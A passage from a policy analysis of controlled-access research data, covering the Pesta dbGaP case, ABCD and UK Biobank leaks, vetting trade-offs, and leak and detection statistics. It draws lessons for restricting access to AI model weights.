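Researchers at other universities complained, and on 19 September NIH told Pesta to stop work on the data and explain himself. He replied, correctly, that the polygenic score request had listed intelligence as a variable. The university left the matter to NIH. In December, Pesta applied to renew that request, and the university and NIH approved it, along with two others. University staff kept certifying that he complied with NIH's rules, although they had received a letter warning that he might have uploaded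 data to a foreign website. White called this negligence at most.

NIH announced its findings in May 2021, 20 months after telling Pesta to stop. He had done research that didn't match the mental health request and had failed to report the 2019 paper. He had also uploaded genetic data to a server in the Netherlands without permission. When he appealed, NIH added that Fuerst apparently held the data and had refused to destroy it. NIH barred Pesta from its controlled data for three years, and the university dismissed him in 2022.

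Pesta said that his research had changed direction, that he believed the polygenic score request covered it, and that the upload was an oversight. White was not persuaded. Even that request had proposed comparing methods, whereas the paper drew conclusions about the causes of racial differences. Pesta also said NIH had told Fuerst that, as a research assistant, he didn't need his own application. If so, Fuerst could access the data without NIH vetting him.

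The requests contained some clues. All three concerned the same dataset, and two mentioned cognitive ability. In the September request, Pesta wrote that he would analyse white and African American samples separately. A reviewer who read the requests side by side might have asked what the project was about. Carter and Butchello's level 4 check, a call to a colleague, might have revealed the sabbatical plan. A simpler rule, approving nothing new for an applicant under investigation, would have prevented the later approvals even if nobody had noticed the clues. It would occasionally delay someone whom a rival had accused unfairly, but only until the investigation ended.

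### The ABCD Study

During the investigation, NIH also approved Pesta's request for data from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, which follows more than 10,000 American children. The data include brain images, test results and genetic information. According to the ABCD Study's *Good open science improves the lives of America's youth*, the applicant gave "deliberately misleading information" and then shared the data with an unauthorised person.

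The case became widely known in January 2026 through the New York Times article *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for 'Race Science'*. The article referred to 16 papers that purported to find biological differences in intelligence between races, and many readers assumed that the papers used ABCD data. The ABCD scientists say that none of them did, and that the researcher who wrote them has published nothing from their study. But the associate with whom he shared the data has since published results from it in online journals. The known misuse of ABCD data is therefore smaller than it first appeared, but vetting still failed.

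NIH has since moved the ABCD data to a new platform with stricter entry rules. According to ABCD Study's *Letter to ABCD Participants and Parents*, applicants must take training in responsible use, work at an accredited institute or university, and have no record of data misuse or scientific misconduct. Pesta worked at a university, and NIH made no finding against him until May 2021, so only the training might have made a difference when he applied. Training won't stop someone determined to mislead NIH, but it makes it harder for them to claim later that they broke the rules by mistake.

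### A faked affiliation and a refusal

The New York Times found that in 2024 an applicant in China obtained the same ABCD data by faking an affiliation with an American institution. This ought to be the easiest deception to catch, because the institution can confirm whether someone works there. No phone call could have confirmed what Pesta intended to publish. The new rule about accredited institutions will help with cases like this only if NIH contacts the institution itself rather than relying on details the applicant supplies.

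In October 2024, UK Biobank said its vetting had blocked Pesta's co-author Kirkegaard and his team at the Human Diversity Foundation because they were not bona fide researchers. It said this after The Guardian reported, based on undercover recordings by HOPE not hate, that the group had the data anyway.

In a recording from November 2023, a writer known as Simon Wright told Kirkegaard that he had downloaded UK Biobank's data and was already working on the intelligence scores. In a separate conversation, Kirkegaard said his group could get such datasets only when an academic passed them on "under the table".

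UK Biobank disputes that the group had individual records. It said none of the people named had ever received approval, and a specialist search of the internet and dark web found nothing of concern. Its analysts thought the group was probably discussing summary data that anyone can download, partly because the transcript mentioned a type of file that UK Biobank doesn't use. Kirkegaard had also previously claimed to have access while still trying to get it.

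One detail in the recordings does suggest that the group has volunteers' individual records. Wright mentioned a column of "EID" numbers, which identify individual volunteers and would not normally appear in summary data. But UK Biobank uses the term in its public documents, so Wright could have known it without having the records. If the group does have them, UK Biobank's reviewers still made the right decision about the group, and someone they had approved probably let a copy out.

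### A worked example

Malicious applicants are presumably rare, so catching them usually means refusing many more honest applicants. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 10,000 applicants are malicious, and that reviewers catch 80 per cent of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuse 5 per cent of the honest ones. The reviewers would stop eight malicious applicants and approve two. They would also turn away about 500 honest people, or roughly 62 for each malicious applicant they stop.

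Stricter reviewers might catch 90 per cent of malicious applicants while refusing 10 per cent of honest ones. One malicious applicant would then get through instead of two, but the reviewers would turn away another 500 honest people.

The value of vetting depends on what one copy of the weights makes possible. If each malicious holder does limited, separate harm, stopping eight out of ten malicious applicants prevents most of it. If any one of them can post the weights for everyone, reviewers have to stop all ten. Assuming reviewers have an independent 80 per cent chance of stopping each applicant, their chance of stopping all ten is 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11 per cent. To raise that to 90 per cent, they would need to catch about 99 per cent of malicious applicants.

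Vetting is less effective when applicants can reapply. Someone with an independent 20 per cent chance of approval at each attempt has a 49 per cent chance of being approved within three attempts. Gatekeepers can reduce this chance by recording whom they refuse, but only if the applicant returns under the same name.

An easier improvement is to check suspicious applications again before refusing them. In the original example, reviewers would flag about 508 applications, few enough to follow up by phone. If the calls cleared nine in ten of the honest applicants, reviewers would refuse only about 50. Some malicious applicants would also persuade the reviewers, so the calls would need to check something specific, such as whether a colleague has heard of the project.

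These rates are invented, and real ones would be very hard to obtain because a malicious applicant who gets through looks like any other approved user until something goes wrong. The example also leaves out people who never apply because they expect to be checked, and deterring them may be the main benefit of vetting.

### Delay and inconsistency

Honest applicants who eventually get approval still have to wait for it. *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing*, a 2014 survey, included 80 respondents who had obtained data from dbGaP, an NIH database. Thirty waited less than three months the first time, and another 30 waited three to four months. In 2017, NIH gave a much shorter average of two weeks, but the figures are from different years and measure different things. NIH counted only its committees' reviews, while the respondents counted everything from filling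 in the form to receiving the data.

Other custodians report waits of weeks rather than months. Dementias Platform UK, which gives researchers access to data from many separate studies, aims for a decision within 28 days. *The Dementias Platform UK (DPUK) Data Portal* reports a median of 28 days but a mean of 40, so some applicants waited much longer than most. The platform treats a request as expired if a study's committee hasn't answered within 200 days. *Integrating whole genome and transcriptome sequencing to characterize the genetic architecture* gives a range of three to nine weeks for three American health studies, including ethics approval.

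Delay alone does little for security. A doctoral student with a thesis deadline may give up or choose another dataset, while a malicious applicant with no deadline can wait.

Approval rates are harder to interpret than waiting times. A committee that approves nearly everyone may be careless, or its applicants may have read the rules before applying. NIH most often refuses applications because of paperwork errors, so its refusals are weak evidence of how many malicious people it stops.

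Committees also differ in how they decide. A 2024 survey of their members around the world, *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data*, found that 11 per cent of committees let one member process a request, 52 per cent assigned it to a few members, and 37 per cent required the full committee. Unanimous agreement was required in 41 per cent of committees, another 41 per cent decided by majority vote, and 15 per cent left the decision to the chair. Most committees received fewer than ten requests a month, but 17 per cent received more than a hundred. For 71 per cent of the members, committee service wasn't explicitly part of their job description.

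Committees with different procedures may still reach the same decision on an application. Testing this would require sending identical requests to several committees. *Leveraging Algorithms to Improve Decision-Making Workflows for Genomic Data Access and Management* describes inconsistent decisions as a growing concern when several committees review the same request. If several committees hold similar data, a malicious applicant needs only one of them to be lenient.

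Software could make some decisions faster and more uniform. *The Data Use Ontology to streamline responsible access to human biomedical datasets* describes a standard set of labels for the uses that a dataset's terms permit. A related paper, *Simplifying research access to genomics and health data with Library Cards*, proposes that researchers prove who they are once and reuse that proof at other repositories. Software would then compare each request with the dataset's labels. This would save honest applicants a lot of repetition, but the software would not check whether the stated purpose was true, so Pesta's requests might well have passed.

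Committee members interviewed for *A qualitative interview study to determine barriers and facilitators* unanimously rejected full automation. Some already ask applicants to clarify their purpose and justify their need for a particular dataset. A person is most likely to notice that something is wrong when asking these questions, so it makes sense to automate the consent matching and spend the time saved on the questions.

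### Asking institutions to vouch

Know Your Customer rules require banks to verify their customers' identities. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes a similar system for biological AI tools. Researchers would apply through their own institution, which would confirm their identity, their role and the project's legitimacy, and check whether they appear on government exclusion lists. The company or laboratory hosting the tool would keep a list of institutions whose checks it accepts, and would set stricter conditions for more dangerous tools.

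The argument for having employers vouch for applicants is that they already know things a host would struggle to find out. An employer has hired the researcher and can see the laboratory, and it often has ethics and biosafety committees. Hosts cannot reliably tell from a protein design whether it is dangerous, so they have good reason to ask who is making it. Employers would also have a reason to vouch carefully, because a host could cut off everyone at an institution that repeatedly vouched for people who misused a tool. Hosts could also share their lists of banned users to stop them from moving to another provider.

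Some programmes already give the applicant's institution a role. The All of Us research programme, another large NIH collection of health data, requires the user's institution to sign an agreement, according to *Cloud-based biomedical data storage and analysis for genomic research*. The Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates work with dangerous pathogens in the United States, lets institutions decide who may handle them, but only after the Justice Department has assessed each person's security risk. Feldman and colleagues cite this programme as a model. Its vetting is considerably stronger than vouching alone, because the Justice Department has access to criminal records and doesn't have to rely on the employer's opinion.

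The Pesta case raises doubts about the proposal. dbGaP already required an institution to vouch for each applicant, and Cleveland State kept vouching for Pesta after outsiders had warned it, even though it depended on NIH and had plenty to lose. The university did dismiss him, so vouching produced accountability, but more than two years after the first complaints. Institutions also want their researchers to have the data, which gives them a reason to sign. And an institution may be tempted to keep quiet about a violation if all its researchers could lose access.

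Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious person may have a genuine affiliation and that a government could set up a front institution. They designed vouching as one of three layers, alongside screening the tool's outputs and monitoring for use that doesn't fit the declared project. Those other two layers require the model to stay on the host's system, so a developer who vets applicants through their institutions and then gives them the weights has adopted only vouching. Feldman and colleagues write that checking identity without monitoring cannot detect gradual misuse.

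### Who fails a legitimacy check

Tests of legitimacy tend to favour people at rich, established institutions, as Carter and Butchello acknowledge and several of the specialists they interviewed pointed out. A new laboratory, a community group or a university in a poorer country may be little known, have few publications and lack a contracts office. Honest researchers there can look less legitimate on paper than Pesta did.

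Feldman and colleagues would let institutions sponsor outsiders, including independent researchers. The sponsor would vet the person and answer for any misuse. This would help people with good connections but could leave those without them worse off, because Feldman and colleagues also want hosts to treat an institution's refusal to sponsor someone as a sign of risk. An institution may refuse simply because it has never heard of the person, or because sponsoring a stranger brings it liability and no benefit.

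They are more convincing when they say that people with no affiliation and no part in advanced biological research have little need for tools that could help design a pandemic pathogen. For such tools, wrongly refusing some honest outsiders may be acceptable. The same argument doesn't work for a general-purpose language model, which a self-employed programmer or a small charity may have good reasons to run.

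Carter and Butchello prefer flexible evidence, so that an applicant without an institutional email address could point to membership of a relevant group or give a reasonable explanation of an affiliation. One of their interviewees wanted a person, not software, to make these judgements. This would be fairer, but a dishonest applicant would also prepare a plausible explanation. It would also take staff time, and a busy reviewer will find it easiest to refuse the applicants who need the most time.

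One specialist pointed out that some scientists may not want to identify themselves because they fear their research interests will expose them to funding cuts or intimidation. A gatekeeper that collects passports and project plans can reduce that fear by deleting the documents after it makes a decision, but it will then have fewer records if it later needs to investigate.

Approval may not be the main obstacle for a poorly funded laboratory. Carter and Butchello note that researchers need computing power and technical skill to use a downloaded tool, and that a host can supply the computing power and make the tool easier to use. A laboratory without suitable computers may gain more from an account on a host's system than from permission to download a model it cannot run.

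## How copies leave approved hands

Approved users can lose control of a copy in several ways, some without bad intent. The table sorts leaks by the route the copy takes. Most examples come from UK Biobank, which published a detailed investigation in June 2026.

| Route | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Careless posting | A user publishes a file without noticing the records in it | UK Biobank records on GitHub |
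| Sharing with colleagues | An approved user gives a copy to someone who never applied | John Fuerst, who apparently held Bryan Pesta's dbGaP data |
| Shared credentials | Someone logs in through an approved user's account | A postgraduate at a Chinese hospital |
| Deliberate resale | Someone offers a copy for money | Three listings on a Chinese marketplace |
| Gatekeeper's error | The gatekeeper approves the wrong person or leaves a way out of its system | Altered records that left UK Biobank's platform as "results" |

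One leak can involve several routes. According to the hospital, the postgraduate borrowed a colleague's account, took data out through a gap in UK Biobank's platform and then offered it for sale.

### Records posted with published code

Some scientific journals require authors to publish the code behind their results so that others can check the analysis. Researchers often put the code on GitHub. UK Biobank accepts this practice, but the code has usually run on participants' records, and researchers sometimes upload the records with it.

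A researcher who has downloaded the data can easily upload records by mistake, for example by keeping them in the same folder as code and results and uploading the whole folder. Records can also be inside the code files. A notebook, a common file type that stores code with its output, may still contain rows of a table that the researcher displayed weeks earlier. Deleting the records later may not help, because a repository normally keeps old versions of its files. UK Biobank's *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* therefore provides for scans of each file's entire history.

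UK Biobank first found participants' records in an online repository in 2022, according to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* (2026). That October, UK Biobank told researchers in a notice, *Use of 3rd party code-sharing repositories (e.g. GitHub)* (2022), that such uploads were unacceptable and could end their access. The uploads continued, and in March 2026 The Guardian reported that records had appeared online on dozens of occasions. One file held millions of hospital diagnoses and their dates for more than 400,000 participants.

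In *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins* (2026), Collins assured UK Biobank participants that their personal information was safe. He said that researchers had posted records unintentionally, in "a small proportion of cases", and that nobody had hacked UK Biobank. In *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously*, Luc Rocher and Jessica Morley, who study privacy and data ethics, accused UK Biobank of playing down the exposure.

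The proportion of researchers who are careless is a poor measure of how many participants they expose, since a single upload covered over 80 per cent of the volunteers. Collins may well be right that the proportion is small, as more than 22,000 researchers have used the data and most have probably never posted a record.

The number of papers also matters. Rocher and Morley put it at more than 18,000, so if only one in a hundred had led to an accidental upload of records, there would have been more than 180 such uploads. Until 2024 most projects kept records on their own computers, where researchers publishing code could upload them by mistake. A researcher who works only on the host's system has no local copy to upload.

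Once records are public, anyone can copy them. GitHub is by far the largest site involved, but UK Biobank has also had to pursue records on Gitee, a Chinese equivalent, and on Zenodo and Software Heritage, which preserve research files and public code. Removing a file from GitHub doesn't remove copies in archives or on other people's laptops.

### Counting the exposures

The published totals differ mainly because the Guardian counted occasions, while Rocher and Morley cited at least 80 legal notices. These notices are copyright complaints like the one Meta sent about LLaMA. GitHub publishes them, so outsiders can check the number.

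In *UK Biobank health data keeps ending up on GitHub*, Rocher, posting as Cynddl, counted 110 notices by 23 April 2026, covering 197 repositories belonging to 170 developers around the world. In June, Rocher said in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security* that the data had leaked publicly "hundreds of times in the past year". That is close to the April count of repositories but not to the count of notices.

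Counting repositories is a better way to measure leaks than counting notices, since one notice can cover many repositories, as Meta's did. But some repositories may be copies of others, so 197 repositories could come from fewer than 197 separate mistakes.

The count also leaves out data that UK Biobank says researchers removed voluntarily, because those removals don't appear in GitHub's published complaints. Other files may have stayed online without a complaint. medConfidential's *The latest (March 2026) Biobank mess (and consequences for everyone else)* (2026) claims that some records were still public months after UK Biobank first heard about them. The number of exposed repositories is therefore probably higher than 197, but nobody has published a complete list.

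### Colleagues who never applied

The legal notices may also be evidence of a less visible leak, from approved users to people without approval. According to medConfidential, UK Biobank admits that it sends a notice only when it has failed to identify the person who uploaded the data. Some of these uploaders may never have had approval. If so, they were probably students, assistants or colleagues who got copies from approved users and posted the records by mistake.

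At least some of the 170 developers may be approved researchers whom UK Biobank failed to match to their GitHub accounts, since people often use nicknames there. UK Biobank now requires researchers to register their repository accounts, which should make it easier to tell approved users from unapproved ones. So far it hasn't said how many of the 170 were approved.

Researchers may share weights informally because approval can take months, and a student who joins a project for the summer could leave before it comes through. Giving the student a folder or a password takes a minute, and the approved user may see it as a shortcut within the team rather than a leak.

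Sharing within a laboratory is also hard to discover. NIH raised Fuerst's apparent possession of Pesta's data only after complaints about a published paper led it to investigate Pesta. In the ABCD case, the unauthorised associate published results from the data. Someone who receives a copy and publishes nothing is much less likely to be noticed, so the known cases are probably a small part of the total.

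These cases also differ in intent. Lending data to a student on the same project breaks the agreement, but the student may still use it for the approved purpose. Pesta's collaborator and the ABCD associate used the data for research that NIH had not approved. A gatekeeper could reduce sharing with students by making it quicker to add them to a project, but that would not stop people who know they would be refused.

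### The sale listings of April 2026

On 14 April 2026 a researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank and asked to remain anonymous. The researcher said someone was offering participants' records on Xianyu, a marketplace owned by Alibaba where members of the public sell to each other. Over the next three days UK Biobank found more than 160 seemingly relevant listings from about 100 sellers.

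Most of the sellers were offering help with analysis, or summary statistics that anyone could download free from research websites, rather than participants' records. Some also mentioned other large health studies, including All of Us in the United States and FinnGen in Finland. Xianyu doesn't store or deliver data, so buyers would receive files some other way. Some sellers mentioned an online storage service.

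Three listings appeared to offer participants' records. UK Biobank compared samples of the data with its own systems and confirmed that they were real. It could also trace the data to particular projects because each project receives different participant codes.

The first listing described records on all 500,000 participants, including coded diagnoses. UK Biobank's staff posed as a buyer and got screenshots from the seller, which they traced to an approved project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The lead researcher said that a postgraduate who wasn't registered on the project had used a registered colleague's account, exported the data and offered it for sale. The project had downloaded data in earlier years, so its computers held copies besides the one the postgraduate took.

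The second listing offered code for extracting protein measurements and included a screenshot showing participants' ID codes. The IDs led to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, which was working with the China-Japan Union Hospital. Chao-Yang's lead researcher contacted the seller, examined a dataset and told UK Biobank that it was not the one the hospital had received. UK Biobank then analysed a copy and found that it came from a different project, at Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital.

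The seller therefore had a screenshot from one project and a dataset from another. The seller may have collected material from several sources, but UK Biobank has not established this. It banned Chao-Yang and its partner while it continued to investigate, and said it might reconsider.

The third listing gave too little detail to identify its source, so UK Biobank asked a contractor to obtain an extract. The extract contained a limited set of health outcomes and came from a project at Tongji Hospital. The lead researcher there said a temporary employee, also not registered on the project, had used a registered researcher's account to export the data. The hospital reported it had inspected the employee's storage devices and found no other UK Biobank data.

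The contractor obtained five datasets from sellers on Xianyu. Four contained only public summary statistics, and the fifth, the Tongji extract, contained participants' records.

On 25 April a second anonymous informant accused MUMDATA, a Chinese company that teaches medical data analysis, of using participants' records without permission. The informant supplied chat messages and a sample dataset. UK Biobank couldn't conclusively link the dataset to any project, but it traced a screenshot in MUMDATA's training materials to a project at Soochow University. It asked the university to explain its relationship with the company and to have the data removed.

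The MUMDATA case is a reason to be careful with the figure of three listings. A seller who offers to analyse UK Biobank's data may be using only public statistics, or may have access to participants' records without advertising them. UK Biobank sensibly classed these services separately from offers of data, but their sellers could still hold copies.

The listings are also not evidence that Chinese institutions leak more than others. UK Biobank searched a Chinese marketplace because someone had warned it about one. A similar search elsewhere might have found other sellers, and the developers named in the GitHub notices come from around the world.

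### What remains unverified

Much of the information about the three listings comes from the institutions involved. The committee that investigated for UK Biobank says it had little opportunity to check their accounts independently. It doesn't know who the sellers were working for, why they were selling or who stood to gain.

Second Xiangya and Tongji both say that someone junior or temporary borrowed an account and acted alone. This may be true, but it is also the least damaging explanation for a hospital that wants to keep its access. A registered researcher who knowingly helped with a sale could give the same explanation. UK Biobank has begun to review the platform's activity logs, which go back to mid-2024 but may be incomplete.

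UK Biobank also believes that nobody bought the data. In April it said only that it was "advised that no sales had been made" (*A message to our participants*). The British minister Ian Murray told the House of Commons that the vendor did not believe anyone had bought the data (Times Higher Education, *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach*, 2026). A marketplace may know whether a customer paid through its website without knowing about a private arrangement or a file sent through another service.

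The contractor received the Tongji extract, and Chao-Yang's lead researcher examined a dataset from the second seller. Both were investigating the leak, so these transfers are consistent with the claim that no ordinary customer bought anything, but they show that the sellers had real records and were willing to send them to someone who asked.

The campaign group medConfidential (2026) goes much further. Its June letter said of UK Biobank's health records, questionnaires and summaries of genetic and protein data, "It has all leaked." The first Xianyu listing and the large file on GitHub make this plausible for a good part of the health records, but they don't establish it for everything on the list. UK Biobank says the whole genome sequences were never available to download.

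Nothing published since June seems to have established who the sellers were or whether anyone else obtained the files. In April the UK's data protection regulator asked UK Biobank for information as part of a criminal enquiry into whether a third party had broken the law, but no outcome appears to be public. According to Caixin, Collins said on 22 October that an independent security company had confirmed that the platform met security requirements. That is good news for future users of the platform, but it can't show where earlier copies went.

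UK Biobank is preparing to restore researchers' access. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites researchers to a session on 16 December about the staged reopening and what they may export from the platform.

### The gatekeeper's own errors

In the sale cases, UK Biobank's system made the leak easier. From August 2024 the platform blocked downloads of the data files it supplied, but researchers could still download files they had created themselves. UK Biobank believes that the people behind the listings altered records and exported them as though they were results. UK Biobank had forbidden this and trained researchers not to do it, but it had no check on exported files to stop them.

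Shared credentials made the gap more serious. UK Biobank had vetted the registered researchers, but the platform could not detect that someone else was using their accounts. After earlier alerts about suspicious activity, the company that runs the platform had added multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. This helps against a stolen password, but much less if the account's owner is willing to pass on a code or log in for a colleague.

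The custodian can also err by approving the wrong applicant, and its own master copy can be stolen. UK Biobank says outside hacking played no part in the April leak, but its committee recommended an external review of its systems because hackers have attacked other healthcare organisations. A theft from the custodian could be worse than a leak from a user, because the custodian holds the complete collection as well as the participants' names and addresses, which are encrypted and stored separately.

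A user's mistake usually exposes one project's copy, but a flaw in the gatekeeper's system can affect every project at once. UK Biobank recognised this when it suspended the whole platform on 23 April and emailed 28,582 researchers, most of whom had no connection to the listings.

### How many copies existed

Between 2012 and mid-2024, UK Biobank let tens of thousands of researchers at about 1,500 institutions download participants' records for more than 4,000 projects.

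Nobody knows how many copies have been made. A project can involve several institutions, each with its own contract. An institution may also involve companies in the same corporate group or outside firms that process data for it, which it must declare in its annual report. Within a laboratory, the same download may sit on a server, a backup drive and a few laptops. The figure of 4,000 projects is therefore best treated as a minimum for the number of copies ever made, though they did not all exist at the same time.

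When UK Biobank made its platform the default in mid-2024, it let about 3,000 ongoing projects keep the data they had downloaded until their contracts ended. About 1,200 of these projects remained by April 2026, and the last should finish by April 2027. Separately, about 200 institutions had exemptions from the download ban, mostly until the end of 2026. Some needed them because the platform lacked suitable tools for analysing medical images.

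The fall from 3,000 projects to 1,200 is a large reduction in risk only if the finished projects deleted their data, and about 700 institutions with expired contracts had not confirmed that they had. UK Biobank stopped most new downloads in one summer, but it will have waited almost three years for the old ones to expire.

### The chance of at least one leak

If each of *n* holders independently has a probability *p* of letting a copy out while they have it, each has a probability of 1 − *p* of keeping it safe. The probability that all of them keep it safe is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the probability of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

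The table applies the formula to holders who each have a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking. The average number of leaks is *n* × *p*.

| Holders | Chance of at least one leak | Average number of leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 4,000 | 98% | 4 |

Doubling the number of holders almost doubles the chance of a leak when there are only a few. Once there are several thousand, a leak is already close to certain, so adding holders mainly increases the number of leaks. To keep the chance of any leak to 10 per cent with 4,000 holders, each holder's chance of leaking the weights would have to be about one in 38,000.

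The risk of a leak also grows the longer holders keep their copies. If each of 1,000 holders has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is 63 per cent over one year and 95 per cent over three.

UK Biobank's record suggests that a leak rate of 0.1 per cent is too low. The three sale listings were traced to four projects, two of them behind the second listing. That is 0.1 per cent of 4,000 projects, counting only the sales that UK Biobank discovered. Careless posting seems to be more common. If each of the 170 developers named in the GitHub notices had data from a different project, about 4 per cent of projects leaked. If every ten developers shared one project's data, the rate was about 0.4 per cent, which would still make a leak 98 per cent likely among 1,000 holders. These are rough estimates, since the 4,000 projects exclude those approved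 after the platform became the default.

Real holders also differ in how careful they are. Imagine 1,000 holders, of whom 990 never leak and ten each have a 10 per cent chance of doing so. The average chance is still 0.1 per cent, and the chance of at least one leak is 65 per cent, slightly higher than when everyone is equally careful. Removing those ten would eliminate the risk, but the gatekeeper would have to know who they were, because removing ten holders at random would barely reduce it.

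Independence is a stronger assumption, because it means that one holder's leak doesn't change the chance that another will leak. It fits UK Biobank's users poorly, because leaks with a common cause tend to cluster. Many users faced the same journals' demands for code, and those on the platform could all exploit the same gap.

A first leak is less likely when leaks cluster, even if the average risk is the same. Suppose a platform has a 10 per cent chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, each of 1,000 holders has a 1 per cent chance of leaking, and if it isn't, nobody leaks. Each holder's overall chance is again 0.1 per cent, but the chance of at least one leak is about 10 per cent, compared with 63 per cent if holders leak independently. The average number of leaks is still one, because a flawed platform would produce about ten. A gatekeeper with no leaks for several years may therefore have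 careful users, or a flaw that nobody has exploited yet.

One leak can also affect how many follow. Publicity about it may make other users more careful, but a seller who makes money may attract imitators. The first leak can also give copies to people who never signed an agreement, and each of them can pass on the data. After someone posts records on GitHub, the number of approved projects is no longer a good guide to how many people have a copy.

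## What audits and monitoring detect

NIH has counted about one violation at dbGaP for every thousand requests it approved. The true rate may be higher, because NIH can count only the violations it learns about, and it has relied heavily on users and outsiders to report them.

### NIH's published counts

By about 2015, NIH had approved nearly 21,000 requests for dbGaP data and knew of 27 violations, according to *Genomic Data Sharing*, a post on its policy blog. To NIH's knowledge, none had harmed a study participant. By 1 July 2018, the totals were 42,292 approved requests and 38 violations, according to NIH's *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations*.

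Later figures cover more than dbGaP. In *Human Genomic Data* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, analysed a list it had obtained of 40 confirmed violations at NIH's genomic repositories between July 2018 and May 2024. In January 2026 the reported total was 63 incidents across NIH's repositories, compared with more than 92,000 approvals, according to NIH.

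| Period | Repositories | Violations or incidents | Approved requests | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 to about 2015 | dbGaP | 27 | Nearly 21,000 | 0.13% |
| 2007 to July 2018 | dbGaP | 38 | 42,292 | 0.09% |
| July 2018 to May 2024 | NIH genomic repositories | 40 | Not given | Unknown |
| Reported in January 2026 | NIH repositories | 63 | Over 92,000 | 0.07% |

The rows count different things, so the falling rate doesn't show that users became more careful. The 38 dbGaP violations and the 40 on GAO's list come from successive periods and add up to 78, which is more than 63. Ten of the 40 were failures to cite an NIH database in a paper, which GAO did not regard as a data management or security violation, but the total without them is still 68. The count of 63 must be based on a narrower definition or a different period.

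The number of requests is also a poor guide to the number of people who hold data. The first 21,000 requests came from just over 3,300 investigators, or about six each. Dividing the 27 violations by investigators instead of requests gives a rate of 0.8 per cent, about six times the rate per request.

NIH may not count requests consistently either. It told GAO that its restricted repositories received about 47,200 requests in the 2023 fiscal year and that it approved around 78 per cent of them. That would be nearly 37,000 approvals in one year, close to dbGaP's total for its first eleven years. Demand has grown, but a jump that large suggests that the two figures use different units.

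### The 38 cases at dbGaP

NIH's *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* describes each of the first 38 cases in a few lines. The table sorts them by who mainly caused the problem and who discovered it. "Submitters" are the researchers who gave their study's data to dbGaP.

| Main cause | Cases | Found by the user | Found by the submitter | Found by NIH | Not stated |
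|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved user or their institution | 18 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| NIH | 12 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Submitter | 8 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 38 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 28 |

A few cases had more than one cause. In one, a submitter uploaded human genetic sequences to an open database while the NIH filter that should have blocked the upload was switched off.

More than half of the cases were not the users' fault. In some, submitters uploaded records of people who had withdrawn from a study or never agreed to share their data widely. In one such case, 64 approved users downloaded the records of 77 people who had not consented. Errors by NIH included a software bug that recorded a refusal as an approval, which let the applicant download the data. Twice, NIH swapped the labels on two datasets, so data meant only for non-profit research appeared open to everyone.

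Of the 18 cases that users caused, seven involved research beyond the approved request and five involved careless handling or sharing. Among those five, one user put data on a sharing site, where three unapproved people downloaded it, and another gave records to a journal that wanted them for peer review. In four other cases, users or their trainees presented or submitted results before an embargo ended, which broke a promise to the original study team but posed no risk to participants. In the remaining two, a researcher changed institution without applying again, and a user found a weakness in their institution's security before anyone exploited it.

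None of the 38 descriptions mentions a false identity, a sale or an attempt to identify a participant. Such cases may not have happened by mid-2018, but users would also be least likely to report them. NIH explains how it learned of a user's violation in only five cases, and each time the user or a trainee came forward. One trainee wrote to ask how to acknowledge a dataset in a conference talk, which revealed that the talk would break the embargo.

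NIH discovered two of the other problems itself. It found one by auditing dbGaP's own files, which it could inspect within its own system. The audit found restricted records in packages meant for general distribution. NIH may also have found some of the 13 user cases that don't explain how they were discovered, but none of the descriptions mentions an audit of a user.

### What GAO found

NIH told GAO that it had identified the 40 later violations through its committees' reviews of annual renewals and closing reports, researchers who reported themselves, and whistleblowers. The committees check whether users kept to their research statement, cited the database and worked only with approved colleagues. They can compare a report with published papers but otherwise depend on what the user chose to include. Bryan Pesta's renewal request, for instance, left out the paper that later got him barred.

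NIH did not proactively audit whether users met specific security requirements, such as encrypting the data or restricting physical access to the servers. It reviewed an institution's security only after it had reason to suspect an incident. GAO concluded that NIH might be missing violations that researchers don't report.

The list of 40 cases supports this concern. Seven were security breaches, such as a compromised server, whereas the 38 earlier cases included no break-ins and only one weakness at a user's institution. Attacks may have become more common, or institutions may have become better at noticing and reporting them. Either way, NIH learned of breaches only after they had happened, although checking the servers beforehand might have prevented them.

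NIH objected that it would be hard to review everyone's compliance because it oversees so much research. This is a fair objection to inspecting every user, but not to inspecting a sample. GAO also pointed out that NIH already collected renewal requests and progress reports and could make more use of them.

### How many violations might go unseen

If NIH detects a share *d* of all violations, the true number is the known number divided by *d*. Nobody knows *d*, but trying several values shows how much the estimate depends on it.

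| Share detected | Violations implied by 38 known cases | Share of 42,292 approved requests |
|---|---|---|
| All | 38 | 0.09% |
| Half | 76 | 0.18% |
| One in ten | 380 | 0.9% |
| One in a hundred | 3,800 | 9% |

If only one in ten violations were detected, the true rate would be 0.9 per cent of requests rather than NIH's 0.1 per cent. More than 99 per cent of requests would still have led to no violation, but the difference between 38 and 380 violations could be very important for a file that becomes public after a single leak.

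If only one in ten of the violations caused by users is detected, the 18 detected cases imply 180 in total, or 0.4 per cent of requests. This calculation applies the same detection rate to all violations, although some are easier to detect than others. NIH may well know about most early publications, because anyone who reads the journal can see them, but it has no way to see a copy on a former colleague's laptop.

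The absence of secret sales from the list is therefore weak evidence that there were none. Suppose NIH had a 5 per cent chance of discovering each sale. If there had been 20 sales, its chance of missing them all would have been 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36 per cent. With 58 sales, that chance would still have been about 5 per cent.

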